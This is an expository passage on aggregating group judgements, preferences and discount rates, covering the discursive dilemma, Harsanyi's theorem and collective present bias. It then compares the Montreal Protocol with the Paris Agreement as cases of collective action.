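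Arrow's theorem shows that no rule meeting his other conditions can guarantee a coherent ranking for every group. Majority voting still works well for groups whose members have compatible rankings.

### Why other rules for combining judgements also fail

List and Pettit proved a corresponding theorem for judgements. They assume that each member's judgements are complete (she accepts either a claim or its negation), consistent (she never accepts both) and deductively closed (she accepts whatever follows from what she accepts). If the group has to judge P, Q, "P and Q" and the negation of "P and Q", no procedure that meets three conditions guarantees that the group's judgements will also have these three properties.

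The first condition, universal domain, requires the procedure to handle every combination of such judgements, even awkward ones. Anonymity means that the result depends on how many members accept a claim, not on who they are, so nobody may have a casting vote or extra weight as an expert. Systematicity means that the group's judgement on a claim depends only on the members' judgements on that claim, and in the same way for every claim. This rules out voting on some claims and inferring others, or requiring a larger majority for some than for others. List and Pettit admit that systematicity is the most controversial condition.

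For the flood-wall committee, the proof starts from anonymity and systematicity, which together imply that only the number of supporters decides whether the committee accepts a claim. P, Q and "not both" have two supporters each, so the committee must accept all three or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "both", which implies P, a claim it has not accepted. The same argument works for any larger odd number of members if we add them in pairs, one who accepts P and Q and one who rejects each of them. With an even number, half the members can accept "both" while the other half accept "not both", so the group must accept both of these claims or neither. Two-thirds majorities and unanimity rules therefore fail as well, although some of them leave questions open instead of producing contradictions.

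### Escapes from the dilemma and what they cost

Real groups often manage to be consistent. List and Pettit explain that they do this by giving up one of the conditions or by accepting less than full rationality. The committee could vote only on P and Q and infer the rest, which would lead it to build the wall. This gives up systematicity, but the committee has a decision and reasons that support it.

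However, deciding premises first can commit a group to something that every member opposes. In List and Pettit's example, three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice makes sense only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each doubts a different premise, so all three oppose the sacrifice, yet every premise has a majority of two to one. If they vote on the premises, they lose their pay rise. Any of them can prevent this by lying. The employee who thinks the guard is useless can vote that the danger is not serious, although he believes it is, and that premise loses its majority. He gets the decision he thinks is right, but the company's official view is now that the danger is not serious, which most of its members reject.

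Members must also agree on which claims are the premises, and List and Pettit point out that one person's premise may be another's conclusion. The choice can matter a great deal to outsiders, as a case in Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) shows. Three judges must grant a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or a forced confession. One judge finds the evidence inadmissible, another finds the confession forced, and the third finds neither. If they vote on each ground separately, the appellant gets no retrial, although two judges believe that the law requires one.

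A group can instead vote only on conclusions. The flood-wall committee would then reject the wall by two votes to one, and a member who cares only about that decision would have no reason to vote insincerely, because the vote is on a single yes-or-no question. But the committee would have no view on whether the river will flood, so it could not explain its decision to residents and would have no basis for judging a proposal to move the hospital to higher ground.

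In *Group Agency*, List and Pettit describe a third way, in which the group takes a provisional vote and checks it against a record of its earlier commitments. If they conflict, the members discuss whether to overturn the new vote or revise an earlier commitment. For instance, when the members of the flood-wall committee see that they are about to pay for a wall, they might reopen the question of whether it would hold. A thoughtful person does something similar when she notices that her opinions conflict, but the group's process takes time and someone has to keep the record. The result may also depend on which question came up first. Members can vote strategically over which commitment to drop, and anyone with the authority to settle that dispute gains influence over the group's other opinions.

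List and Pettit discuss other ways to avoid contradictions that suit some groups better. One person can have the authority to resolve them, as directors often do in companies, but then members no longer count equally. A group can also accept a claim only if a large enough majority supports it. With k questions, requiring a majority of more than (k − 1)/k prevents contradictions, because fewer than one member in k rejects each accepted claim, so at least one consistent person accepts them all. Ten connected questions would require a majority of more than 90 per cent, and the group may never decide anything. Members may also be alike enough that the problem doesn't arise. If they can be lined up so that the supporters of each claim are all on one side of its opponents, and their number is odd, the majority always agrees with the person in the middle, who is consistent. Discussion may make such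 an ordering possible, but it isn't guaranteed to.

### A group's view and its members' views

List and Pettit conclude from these results that an organised group can be an agent, but only if its view on a question can differ from the result of a simple count of its members' views.

List distinguishes two meanings of "a group's opinion". An aggregate attitude is a summary of what members think, such as a poll result. The people polled may have no connection to one another, and they don't form an agent, so it is no surprise if their majority opinions are inconsistent. A corporate attitude is one that the group itself holds and acts on, so inconsistency is a defect. The majority row of the flood-wall table shows aggregate attitudes. To have corporate attitudes, the committee must resolve the contradiction.

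Suppose the committee settles premises first. Ann supports the wall, Ben and Carla oppose it, and the town builds it. If Ben and Carla had each rejected both P and Q, the members' views about the wall would have been the same, but the town would not have built it. The committee's opinion about the wall is therefore determined by the procedure and the members' opinions on all the connected questions, not by their opinions about the wall alone. An individualist can accept this, because the committee's opinion still comes entirely from its members and their rules, even though it is non-summative.

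Even with a good procedure, a committee is an agent only if its members also put its decisions into effect and stand by them. The earlier doubt about groups whose members vote strategically still applies.

### Harsanyi's sum

The best formal argument for giving a group a utility function is due to the economist John Harsanyi, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). A utility function assigns a number to each outcome. An agent who obeys expected utility theory chooses the gamble with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by their probabilities. Harsanyi assumed that all the members obey this theory, that the group does too, and that everyone agrees on the probabilities. He added a version of the Pareto principle, according to which the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member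 is. He proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, apart from an arbitrary constant:

U = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

Here u₁ is the first member's utility and a₁ is her weight. The Pareto condition ensures that the group's valuation of a gamble depends only on how much each member values it. Mixing two gambles, say by tossing a coin to choose between them, averages each member's expected utility. It must average the group's in the same way, which is possible only if the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

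The result is compatible with Arrow's theorem because Harsanyi used more information. Arrow's rules use only rankings, whereas choices between gambles also show how strong a preference is. If Ann would give up a guaranteed pool for a gamble with a 10% chance of a library and a 90% chance of a park, she cares far more about getting the library than about whether the town gets a pool or a park. Once each option has a number, the group's preferences cannot form a cycle.

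Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights, and choosing them requires some way of comparing Ann's utilities with Ben's. It is also debatable whether a group should obey expected utility theory. Suppose two people have an equal claim to a good that only one of them can have. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that tossing a coin for it seems fairer than simply giving it to the first person, yet the weighted sum is the same either way. More importantly for humanity, Harsanyi assumed that the group has coherent preferences and showed what they would have to be like. A critic of Ord can accept the theorem and still deny that humanity has coherent preferences.

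### When members disagree about the facts

People disagree about probabilities as well as about what is worth having. Philippe Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, dropped Harsanyi's assumption of shared probabilities and asked whether a group could still have its own utilities and probabilities while respecting its members' unanimous preferences. He found that, outside some special cases, it could do so only by adopting one member's probabilities or one member's utilities outright. Under a stronger version of the Pareto principle, which also covers cases where some members are indifferent, the group could not do it at all.

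Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, illustrate the conflict with a duel. Each of two gentlemen assigns a utility of 1 to winning, −5 to losing and 0 to not fighting. Each is 85 per cent sure he will win, so each expects 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 from a duel and prefers to fight. But if we add their utilities with equal weights, a duel is worth −4 whoever wins. A group that cared about both men equally would therefore not want them to fight, whatever it believed about their chances, even though both men want to.

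Mongin himself responded by rejecting the Pareto principle in such cases. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, which he wrote in 1997 and published in 2015, he imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer, fast-modernising neighbour. Some are keen to lose their traditional way of life and expect the bridge to end it. Others love that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. At least one group will regret supporting the bridge. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity, because people agree on what to do but have conflicting reasons, and he argues that it gives an international organisation no case for funding the bridge.

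The reply restores much of Harsanyi's result. Gilboa and colleagues require the group to be indifferent between two options when all its members are, but only if the members agree on the probabilities of the options' outcomes. They prove that the group's utility is then a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and its probabilities are a weighted average of the members' probabilities. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) defend a related restriction on the ground that beliefs, unlike tastes, can be wrong. If I swap my apple for your pear because we like different fruit, we both gain, but if we bet on a horse race because each of us is sure of winning, one of us is mistaken.

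Even agreement about probabilities can mislead, however. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball from an urn that contains many black balls and very few white ones, and neither sees the other's ball. Both happen to draw white, and each assumes that the other drew black, so both say that the number of white balls drawn is probably odd. An observer who hears both answers can infer that the number is even, because anyone who had drawn a black ball would have said "even". The group should therefore believe the opposite of what both its members believe, at least until they talk to each other. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises a similar objection to the restriction that Gilboa and colleagues proposed, which may require a group to follow preferences that its members would abandon if they shared what they know.

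Averaging probabilities can also make a group inconsistent when it learns something. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) gives a version of the duel in which the second gentleman may have a superior weapon. The group's averaged probabilities are 50 per cent that the first man is stronger, 10 per cent that the second is, and 40 per cent that the second has the better weapon. On learning that there is no such weapon, the group should raise the first man's chances to 50/60, or about 83 per cent. But if both men update their own probabilities and the group averages them again, it gets 72 per cent. With the utilities in Dietrich's example, the duel is worth fighting at 83 per cent but not at 72, so the group would plan to fight if there turned out to be no superior weapon, and then refuse on learning that there was none. Dietrich proves that a group can avoid this if, instead of averaging,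 it raises each member's probability to the power of that member's weight, multiplies the results and rescales them to add up to one. A group can therefore be fully rational in the orthodox sense, but it must sometimes be willing to overrule all of its members.

### The representative consumer

Dietrich observes that economists routinely model households, firms, governments and entire societies as rational agents without modelling their members. Macroeconomists usually do this with a representative consumer, an imaginary person whose purchases stand for those of a whole population. Alan Kirman attacked this practice in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (1992), arguing that even if every individual is rational, there is no good reason to expect their combined behaviour to look like that of one rational individual.

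Suppose a government takes a hundred pounds from someone who would have spent it on wine and gives it to someone who spends it on bread. Prices and total income are unchanged, so a single consumer with the country's total income would buy the same things as before, but the country now buys more bread and less wine. In general, a single consumer can represent the country only if everyone would spend an extra pound in the same way. Kirman also argued that a representative consumer who fits today's figures may respond to a new tax quite differently from the people she represents.

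Kirman's most striking point is that a representative consumer whose choices match the totals perfectly may still prefer one policy to another when every actual person prefers the second. An economist could then predict a country's spending correctly and still give advice that everybody there would have reason to reject. Kirman concluded that the representative agent deserved a decent burial. That is too harsh for questions where differences between people hardly matter, and for other questions many economists now use models with several kinds of household. But his warning is fair for anyone studying why people fail to cooperate, because a model with only one person cannot contain a collective action problem.

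### Two difficulties for a civilisation

A committee can choose among the ways out of the discursive dilemma because it has a chair, minutes and rules about who may vote. Humanity has no agreed decision procedure, so any aggregate attitudes an observer computes for it depend on the rule she picks. List cites the political scientist William Riker, who argued that there is no "will of the people" apart from the voting procedure that produces it. If every person has one vote, India's 1.4 billion people outweigh Tuvalu's ten thousand or so, but in the United Nations General Assembly each country has one vote. "Humanity wants to keep the Moon free of weapons" could therefore be true under one rule and false under the other.

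Humanity could not settle which rule to use just by voting, because that vote would need a rule too. States have faced the same problem and overcome it, usually because most people came to accept a procedure that a few had imposed. The same could happen for humanity as a whole, but until then the goals attributed to it depend partly on who chooses the rule for combining its members' goals.

The other difficulty would remain even with a perfect procedure, because Harsanyi's sum runs over a fixed list of members, and a civilisation's choices change who is on that list. Suppose one policy leads to ten billion people with a utility of 8 each, and another to thirty billion with a utility of 4 each. The second has the higher total, 120 billion against 80 billion, but the first has the higher average. With a fixed population, totals and averages give the same ranking, so Harsanyi did not have to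 choose between them.

The policies may also produce different individuals. Parfit pointed out in *Reasons and Persons* that a large change in energy policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so that after a century or two there may be nobody alive who would have existed under the alternative. No future person can then prefer the other policy because she would have been better off under it, and the Pareto principle cannot rank the two by the interests of people who exist under both. Ord's adolescent doesn't face this problem when she chooses a career, because she will be the one who lives with the choice, even though it will change her tastes.

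A civilisation also shapes what its later members want. If Ann could appoint two new colleagues who share her opinions, the committee would approve the flood wall unanimously, but the vote wouldn't be evidence that the town needed one. Similarly, people who grow up in crowded cities may be glad that their ancestors built over the countryside, while the descendants of a civilisation that preserved it might be just as glad that it did. Consulting only people alive today avoids this circularity, but it leaves out almost everyone Ord's perspective of humanity was meant to include.

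## A society's discount rate: why a group may not keep to its own plans

Suppose a civilisation consults only the people alive today. They will still disagree about how much the future should count. If they average their opinions, the group may make a plan and later abandon it, even though no member has changed their mind or learned anything new.

Discounting a benefit means counting it for less because it comes later. A person's discount factor is the value she puts on a benefit next year as a fraction of the same benefit now, so someone with a factor of 0.9 is indifferent between ten units next year and nine today. Her discount rate is the yearly percentage by which the value shrinks. Small differences in the rate have large effects over long periods because the shrinkage compounds. At 1 per cent a year, a benefit 500 years away counts for about 1/150 as much as the same benefit now. At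 4 per cent it counts for about one part in 500 million, so saving a million lives in 500 years would matter less than saving one person today. Ord's case for the far future therefore works only if we discount lives very little or not at all.

Some people discount future benefits simply because they prefer to have good things sooner, which economists call pure time preference. Others do so because they expect future people to be richer and so gain less from an extra pound, or because they think the benefit may never arrive.

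### A plan that both members leave unchanged and the pair abandons

Dora and Evan make decisions together about benefits they will share. Dora's discount factor is 0.9 and Evan's is 0.5, and they choose the option with the higher average of their two valuations.

| Option | Value to Dora | Value to Evan | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 13 a year from now | 11.7 | 6.5 | 9.1 |
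| 10 in year 10 | 3.49 | 0.01 | 1.75 |
| 13 in year 11 | 4.08 | 0.006 | 2.04 |

If someone offers Dora and Evan 10 now or 13 a year later, they jointly take the 10. If the choice is instead between 10 in year 10 and 13 in year 11, they plan today to wait for the 13. But when year 10 comes, they face the original choice again and take the 10. Their joint decision changes even though Dora wanted to wait all along and Evan never did.

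They reverse their plan because Evan hardly cares what happens in ten years. Dora values a benefit in year 10 about 357 times as highly as he does, so her preference decides the plan. By the time year 10 arrives, a benefit in that year matters as much to him as to her, and his impatience has its full effect on their choice. Economists call this pattern present bias. People show it when they resolve to start saving next year and then put it off again. An observer who saw only the pair's choices might conclude that they are weak-willed, though neither of them is.

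### Jackson and Yariv's theorem

Jackson and Yariv (2015), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, proved that the problem extends beyond averaging. In their theorem, each member has a constant discount factor, and all members judge the same stream of benefits over several years. The group ranks such streams with a smooth utility function that satisfies the Pareto principle. The group is time-consistent, in their sense, if its ranking of two streams stays the same when both start later, and doesn't depend on years in which the streams are identical. If the members' discount factors differ, the group can meet all these requirements only by adopting the preferences of one member, or of members who share a discount factor.

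To see why, suppose that Dora and Evan try to be consistent by using 0.7 every year. Someone offers them 47 extra units now and 100 extra units in two years, in return for 140 units next year. To Dora the deal is worth 47 − 126 + 81 = 2, and to Evan it is worth 47 − 70 + 25 = 2, so both want it. At a factor of 0.7 it is worth 47 − 98 + 49 = −2, so the pair turns it down. In their proof, Jackson and Yariv construct a deal of this kind for any compromise between the members' factors. The deal needs at least three dates, because with only two, an average factor would never overrule a unanimous preference.

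If the group uses a weighted sum of its members' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, the inconsistency always takes the form of present bias when the members differ only in patience. An earlier version of the paper, Jackson and Yariv (2011), gives an example in which the members' discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average weight on a benefit t years away is then 1/(1 + t), which is hyperbolic discounting, a standard formula for present bias in individuals. Majority voting is no better, because unless most members share a discount factor, majority preferences will cycle over some streams, as the committee's did over the library, the pool and the park.

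"Dictator" is a harsh word for what the theorem requires, since a group can adopt one member's discount factor without giving her any power. If her discount factor is in the middle of the group's range, the others may not mind much. But the group will still sometimes choose what she prefers even when everyone else disagrees.

Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, also tested how people choose on behalf of others. Sixty subjects at the University of California, Los Angeles, each made 38 choices between two sets of payments to a group of three, whose discount factors the experimenters assigned. In one choice, the first recipient had a factor of 0.2, the second had 0.9, and the third got 80 cents either way. The first two would each get either 105 cents immediately, worth the full 105 to both, or 160 cents one period later, worth 32 to the first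 and 144 to the second. When the experimenters delayed both payments by a period, the earlier one was worth 21 and 95, and the later one 6 and 130. Someone who wants the largest total value will choose the earlier payment in the first case (210 against 176) and the later one in the second (116 against 136). More than a third of the subjects did so.

Across all such choices, three quarters of the subjects showed present bias and only one of the sixty was time-consistent. Just under a third chose as if they cared only about the total, and the rest also gave some weight to equality.

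The experiment is better evidence of how people balance others' interests than of whether groups keep to their plans. The subjects saw amounts of money from which the experimenters had already deducted the discount, and nobody had to wait. Millner and Heal (2016) object in *Collective Intertemporal Choice* that a proper test would let the first period pass and then ask the same subject whether to continue with the option she had chosen.

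### Why the lowest rate dominates

Over a long enough horizon, the average of Dora's and Evan's valuations is practically half of Dora's. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, derived a similar result for a planner who doesn't know future interest rates. He argued that she should average the possible discount factors, not the rates. Suppose she gives equal odds to continuously compounded rates of 1 per cent and 7 per cent.

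| Years away | Value at 1% | Value at 7% | Average value | Single rate with the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.497 | 0.701 | 3.6% |
| 50 | 0.607 | 0.030 | 0.318 | 2.3% |
| 100 | 0.368 | 0.001 | 0.184 | 1.7% |
| 300 | 0.050 | almost 0 | 0.025 | 1.2% |

If the discount rate is equally likely to be 1 or 7 per cent, a benefit 100 years away is worth about 0.18 of its face value. At the average rate of 4 per cent, it would be worth only 0.018. The 7 per cent scenario contributes little to the 0.18, because a century of compounding at that rate reduces the benefit to almost nothing. The result requires that a low rate could last once it arrives. If rates eventually drift back to normal, Weitzman expected the result to hold for some centuries but not for millennia.

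Averaging future values seems to give the opposite answer. A pound invested for a century grows to £2.72 at 1 per cent and to about £1,097 at 7 per cent, an average of about £550. A project that costs a pound today and pays only £100 in a century looks like a worse investment, although Weitzman's method values that £100 at £18 today. Economists call this conflict the Weitzman–Gollier puzzle. Freeman (2010) showed that averaging future values can lead a planner to reject projects that would raise expected utility, and concluded that Weitzman was right within his own model.

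In a later paper, Weitzman (2001), in *Gamma Discounting*, applied the method to opinions. He asked economists which real interest rate, that is, the rate after inflation, they would use for projects to limit climate change, and 2,160 replied. Their answers ran from −3 to 27 per cent, with a mean of about 4 and a median of 3. The answers roughly followed a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of high values. With mean μ and standard deviation σ, averaging the discount factors gives a rate for year t of

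r(t) = μ / (1 + tσ²/μ)

With the survey's mean of 3.96 per cent and standard deviation of 2.94, the discount rate falls to about 1.2 per cent by year 100. *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) describes the very long run with a borrowed phrase, "dictatorship of the patient".

But uncertainty and disagreement have different consequences for planning. A planner who is unsure about future interest rates will learn more over time, and if she then changes her plan, she is responding to evidence. Economists who disagree because some care more about later generations may never find evidence that settles their disagreement. If a government averages their discount factors afresh every year, it will reverse its plans just as Dora and Evan do.

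### What experts recommend and what governments use

In *Discounting disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) asked economists for their reasons, which Weitzman had not done in his survey. They identified 627 potential experts from publications on discounting and obtained 185 sets of figures. The recommended rates ran from 0 to 10 per cent, with a mean of 2.27 and a median of 2. Over three quarters of the experts found 2 per cent acceptable, and 92 per cent would have been comfortable with some rate between 1 and 3.

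The survey also asked about the parts of the Ramsey rule, named after the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey:

discount rate = δ + ηg

Here δ is the rate of pure time preference, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly the value of an extra pound falls as people get richer. The experts' answers for δ ranged from 0 to 8 per cent, with 0 the most common answer and 0.5 the median. Many did not follow the rule when they recommended an overall rate, often because they wanted to allow for uncertainty or for the growing scarcity of natural goods.

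Agreement on a 2 per cent discount rate can therefore hide a disagreement about ethics, much as everybody in Mongin's example wanted the bridge for conflicting reasons. With η equal to 1, one economist may reach 2 per cent by treating all generations equally and expecting 2 per cent growth, while another may combine 1 per cent pure time preference with 1 per cent growth. If growth stopped, the first would recommend a rate of 0 and the second a rate of 1 per cent.

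British officials use the Green Book to compare the costs and benefits of public projects. In February 2026, HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* set the discount rate for short-term proposals at 3.5 per cent in real terms. An independent review of this rate, HM Treasury's *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review*, divides it into 0.5 per cent for pure time preference, 1 per cent for the risk of catastrophe and 2 per cent for growth, with η set at 1. Officials use lower rates for projects lasting more than 30 years. Mark Freeman and Ben Groom, two of the economists who conducted the Drupp survey, led the review, and HM Treasury published its conclusions on 30 June 2026.

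A schedule of declining rates can produce the same reversal as an average. An appraisal made today applies a low rate to a choice between two distant years, but an appraisal made when those years are close applies the higher short-term rate. Officials can defend the change if the low rate reflected uncertainty that has since been resolved, but if it reflected a compromise between patient and impatient people, they have abandoned that compromise.

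Changes of government can move the rate much faster, even if no voter becomes more or less patient. In the United States, officials put a price on the damage from each ton of carbon dioxide. According to the Cato Institute's *How Should We Value the Future*, that price was 7 dollars or less in Donald Trump's first term and 190 dollars under Joe Biden, and much of the volatility comes from the choice of discount rate.

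### Changing the members' weights

Millner and Heal argue that a group can plan consistently without a dictator. They separate two properties that Jackson and Yariv's definition combines. Preferences are time-consistent if the plan that is best today is still best when it is time to carry it out. They are time-invariant if the group judges the years ahead in the same way whatever the date. A person with a constant discount factor has both properties, but a group whose members differ in patience can have only one, unless it ignores everyone except members who are equally patient.

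If the group gives up time invariance, it can keep to its plan by changing its members' weights. Each member's weight in year t must be proportional to her original weight times her discount factor to the power t. Dora and Evan start as equals, so in year 10 her opinion must count 357 times as much as his. The pair's discount factor for the next year is then about 0.899, so waiting for the 13 is worth 11.7, and they wait as planned.

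Millner and Heal give an example in which reducing Evan's weight seems fair, though it may look like a trick for silencing him. Twins Ada and Bertha inherit a fortune at 60, and a planner divides it equally between them. Ada spends her share quickly and Bertha saves hers. If the planner returns ten years later and gives the sisters equal weight again, she will take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada. Most people would object that Ada has already had her share of the enjoyment. Counting each twin's satisfaction from the day of the inheritance gives the same result as letting Ada's weight shrink.

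Their other example is closer to the case of a civilisation. A country discovers enough oil to last for generations, and in each period the living citizens decide how much to extract. Some care a great deal about their descendants and others don't. Millner and Heal think that each generation will probably weigh its own members' opinions afresh, so time invariance describes what happens better than time consistency does. They don't claim that generations ought to decide this way. The impatient citizens of a later generation also differ from Ada. They may have had no share in what their impatient predecessors spent, so it would be hard to persuade them that their votes should count for less.

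This makes the charge that "humanity broke its promise" ambiguous. If the people who made the plan abandoned it, they were inconsistent, but if their grandchildren did, one group declined to carry out another's wishes, and each generation may have been consistent.

### Institutions that could hold a group to its plan

Dividing the property works well when it is possible. If Dora and Evan each own half of the claim, he can take 5 in year 10 and she can take 6.5 in year 11, which leaves no joint decision to reverse. Evan would also sell his say over year 10 for very little today, because 10 units in that year are worth only 0.01 to him. Neither method helps much with a stable climate, because nobody can divide it into private shares and people not yet born cannot sell their votes.

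A group can instead hand the decision to someone who must follow the original plan. Dora and Evan could appoint a trustee with instructions to wait for the 13. A country could put its oil revenue into a fund and require a two-thirds majority to withdraw more than a fixed share each year. These arrangements must take the decision away from the current majority. Lizzeri and Yariv (2017), in *Collective Self-Control*, studied present-biased voters and found that collective decisions about consumption alone gave them no commitment. Such voters face the same temptation when they vote as when they make private choices.

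A trust is only as secure as the courts that enforce it, and a legislature that can create a fund can usually abolish it. States can strengthen their promises to one another by treaty, but humanity as a whole has no outside court to enforce its plans. It would have to rely on later generations respecting the rules or on actions they cannot undo. A patient civilisation that wanted to leave its coal in the ground could flood the mines, but then its descendants could not easily reach the coal even if they needed it far more than anyone had expected.

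## The ozone layer and the climate: when states act together and when they do not

Governments have kept at least one long-term plan without an outside court to enforce it. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, they agreed to cut production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and they have since almost stopped producing them. Sandberg cites the protocol as a case of successful global action. The same governments have promised to limit global warming but are far from doing so. If humanity were a single agent, it would be puzzling that it protects the ozone layer and neglects the climate, since it needs both. What each state stood to gain from acting explains much of the difference.

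### How the Montreal Protocol works

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and damages crops. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foams. These gases rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported that the layer over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol two years later, and it is one of the few treaties that every state has ratified, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

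The treaty requires each party to cut its production and consumption of the listed chemicals by fixed percentages by fixed dates. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, so a country can't meet its target by closing its factories and buying from abroad. The original text only required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, but the parties later agreed to a complete phase-out by 1996. Developing countries get more time. For HCFCs, the milder chemicals that first replaced CFCs, the final dates are 2030 for developed countries and 2040 for developing ones, according to Perfil's *Qué es el Protocolo de Montreal*.

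Parties may not trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, or import refrigerators and similar products containing CFCs from those countries. A country that stayed out therefore lost more suppliers and customers each time another country joined. China and India still stayed out at first. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the parties had agreed to set up a Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries cover the extra cost to poorer countries of switching to other chemicals.

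The parties can also change the rules. To add a new chemical, they amend the treaty, and the amendment binds only the states that ratify it. To tighten the timetable for a chemical already on the list, they need only an "adjustment", which binds every party. If they cannot reach consensus on an adjustment, they can adopt it by a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing countries and most of the developed ones. The parties therefore have a procedure for deciding as a group, which Maheshwari found missing in humanity, and on some questions the group can overrule its members. In practice they negotiate until nobody objects. In July 2026 they could not agree on who should fill a seat on one of their committees, and a vote would be the first failure of consensus in the treaty's history, according to a draft report from the Ozone Secretariat.

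### What the treaty has achieved

The parties have phased out nearly 99 per cent of the banned substances, according to the 2022 UN-backed scientific assessment cited in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). The assessment projected that, under current policies, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. Researchers now expect the Antarctic hole to recover in the 2070s, as The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports. The executive summary of the next assessment is already out and, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), the full text is due at the end of 2026.

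The size of the hole in any one year is a poor guide to progress. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring because an unusually strong ring of polar winds enlarged it. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimates that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been as abundant as at their peak in 2000.

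CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, so the treaty has slowed global warming. IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations, cites an estimate that the original measures will avert up to 1°C of warming by 2050. Industry largely replaced CFCs and HCFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage the ozone layer but trap heat. In 2016 the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment, which commits countries to cut HFC consumption by 80 per cent by 2047 and could avoid up to another 0.5°C by 2100, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

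However, the treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, because negotiators believed that only 0.5 per cent would leak and that production would fall. Instead, this use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 per cent now leaks. Down To Earth reports research suggesting that these leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery in the middle latitudes by six to eleven years. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) records that the parties postponed a decision on the problem at their November 2025 meeting.

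Funding has also become harder to agree on. The Fund received a record 965 million dollars for 2024–2026, and the treaty's expert panel estimated that it would need 1.2 to 1.7 billion for the following three years. The parties settled on 695 million, according to VietnamPlus's *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam's emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026).

### The Paris Agreement and the emissions gap

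In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments agreed to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, the agreement has no common timetable for cuts. Each country writes its own pledge and submits a new one every five years. It must try to meet the pledge and report on its progress, but the compliance committee cannot punish it for falling short. The agreement also does not restrict trade with countries that stay out.

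Every year the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) compares the pledges with what the temperature goals require. Its 2026 edition estimates that the world emitted the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, about the same as the year before. UNEP also concludes that governments can no longer avoid exceeding 1.5°C by more than a tenth of a degree. They could still keep the peak to 1.7 or 1.8°C and have an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) gives the cuts this would take, compared with 2025 emissions:

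| | Cut needed | Cut if countries fully carry out their latest pledges |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 18% | 5–8% |
| By 2035 | 45% | 11–15% |

If governments continue with their current policies, UNEP expects warming of 2.8°C by 2100. If they carry out their pledges and make similar efforts afterwards, it expects 2.6°C, and if they also meet their longer-term net-zero targets, about 2.1°C.

A year earlier, UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) had put warming under the pledges at 2.3 to 2.5°C. Anne Olhoff, a co-author of the new edition, attributes the worse outlook to the United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and to upward revisions of past emissions, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026). The gap between what countries have pledged and what their policies will deliver has narrowed, but largely because UNEP stopped counting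 the American pledge after the withdrawal. An individual can also narrow the gap between her goals and her conduct by abandoning a goal, as a smoker does when she gives up trying to quit.

### A game of ten countries

The economist Scott Barrett has studied why some environmental treaties work and others don't, most fully in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). He argues that a treaty has to be self-enforcing, because no world government can force states to keep it. This means that no member can gain by leaving and no outsider can gain by joining, once we allow for how the others would respond. Members must also be willing to carry out any punishment that holds the treaty together.

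Suppose there are ten equal countries. A country that cuts its emissions gives up 4, and its cut gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. If all ten cut, each gets 10 − 4 = 6, whereas if none does, each gets 0. But a country that cuts alone gets 1 − 4 = −3, and one that refuses while the other nine cut gets 9. Whatever the others do, a country is worse off by 3 if it cuts. This is a collective action problem, in which all ten countries can end up with 0 even if none of them is short-sighted or ignorant.

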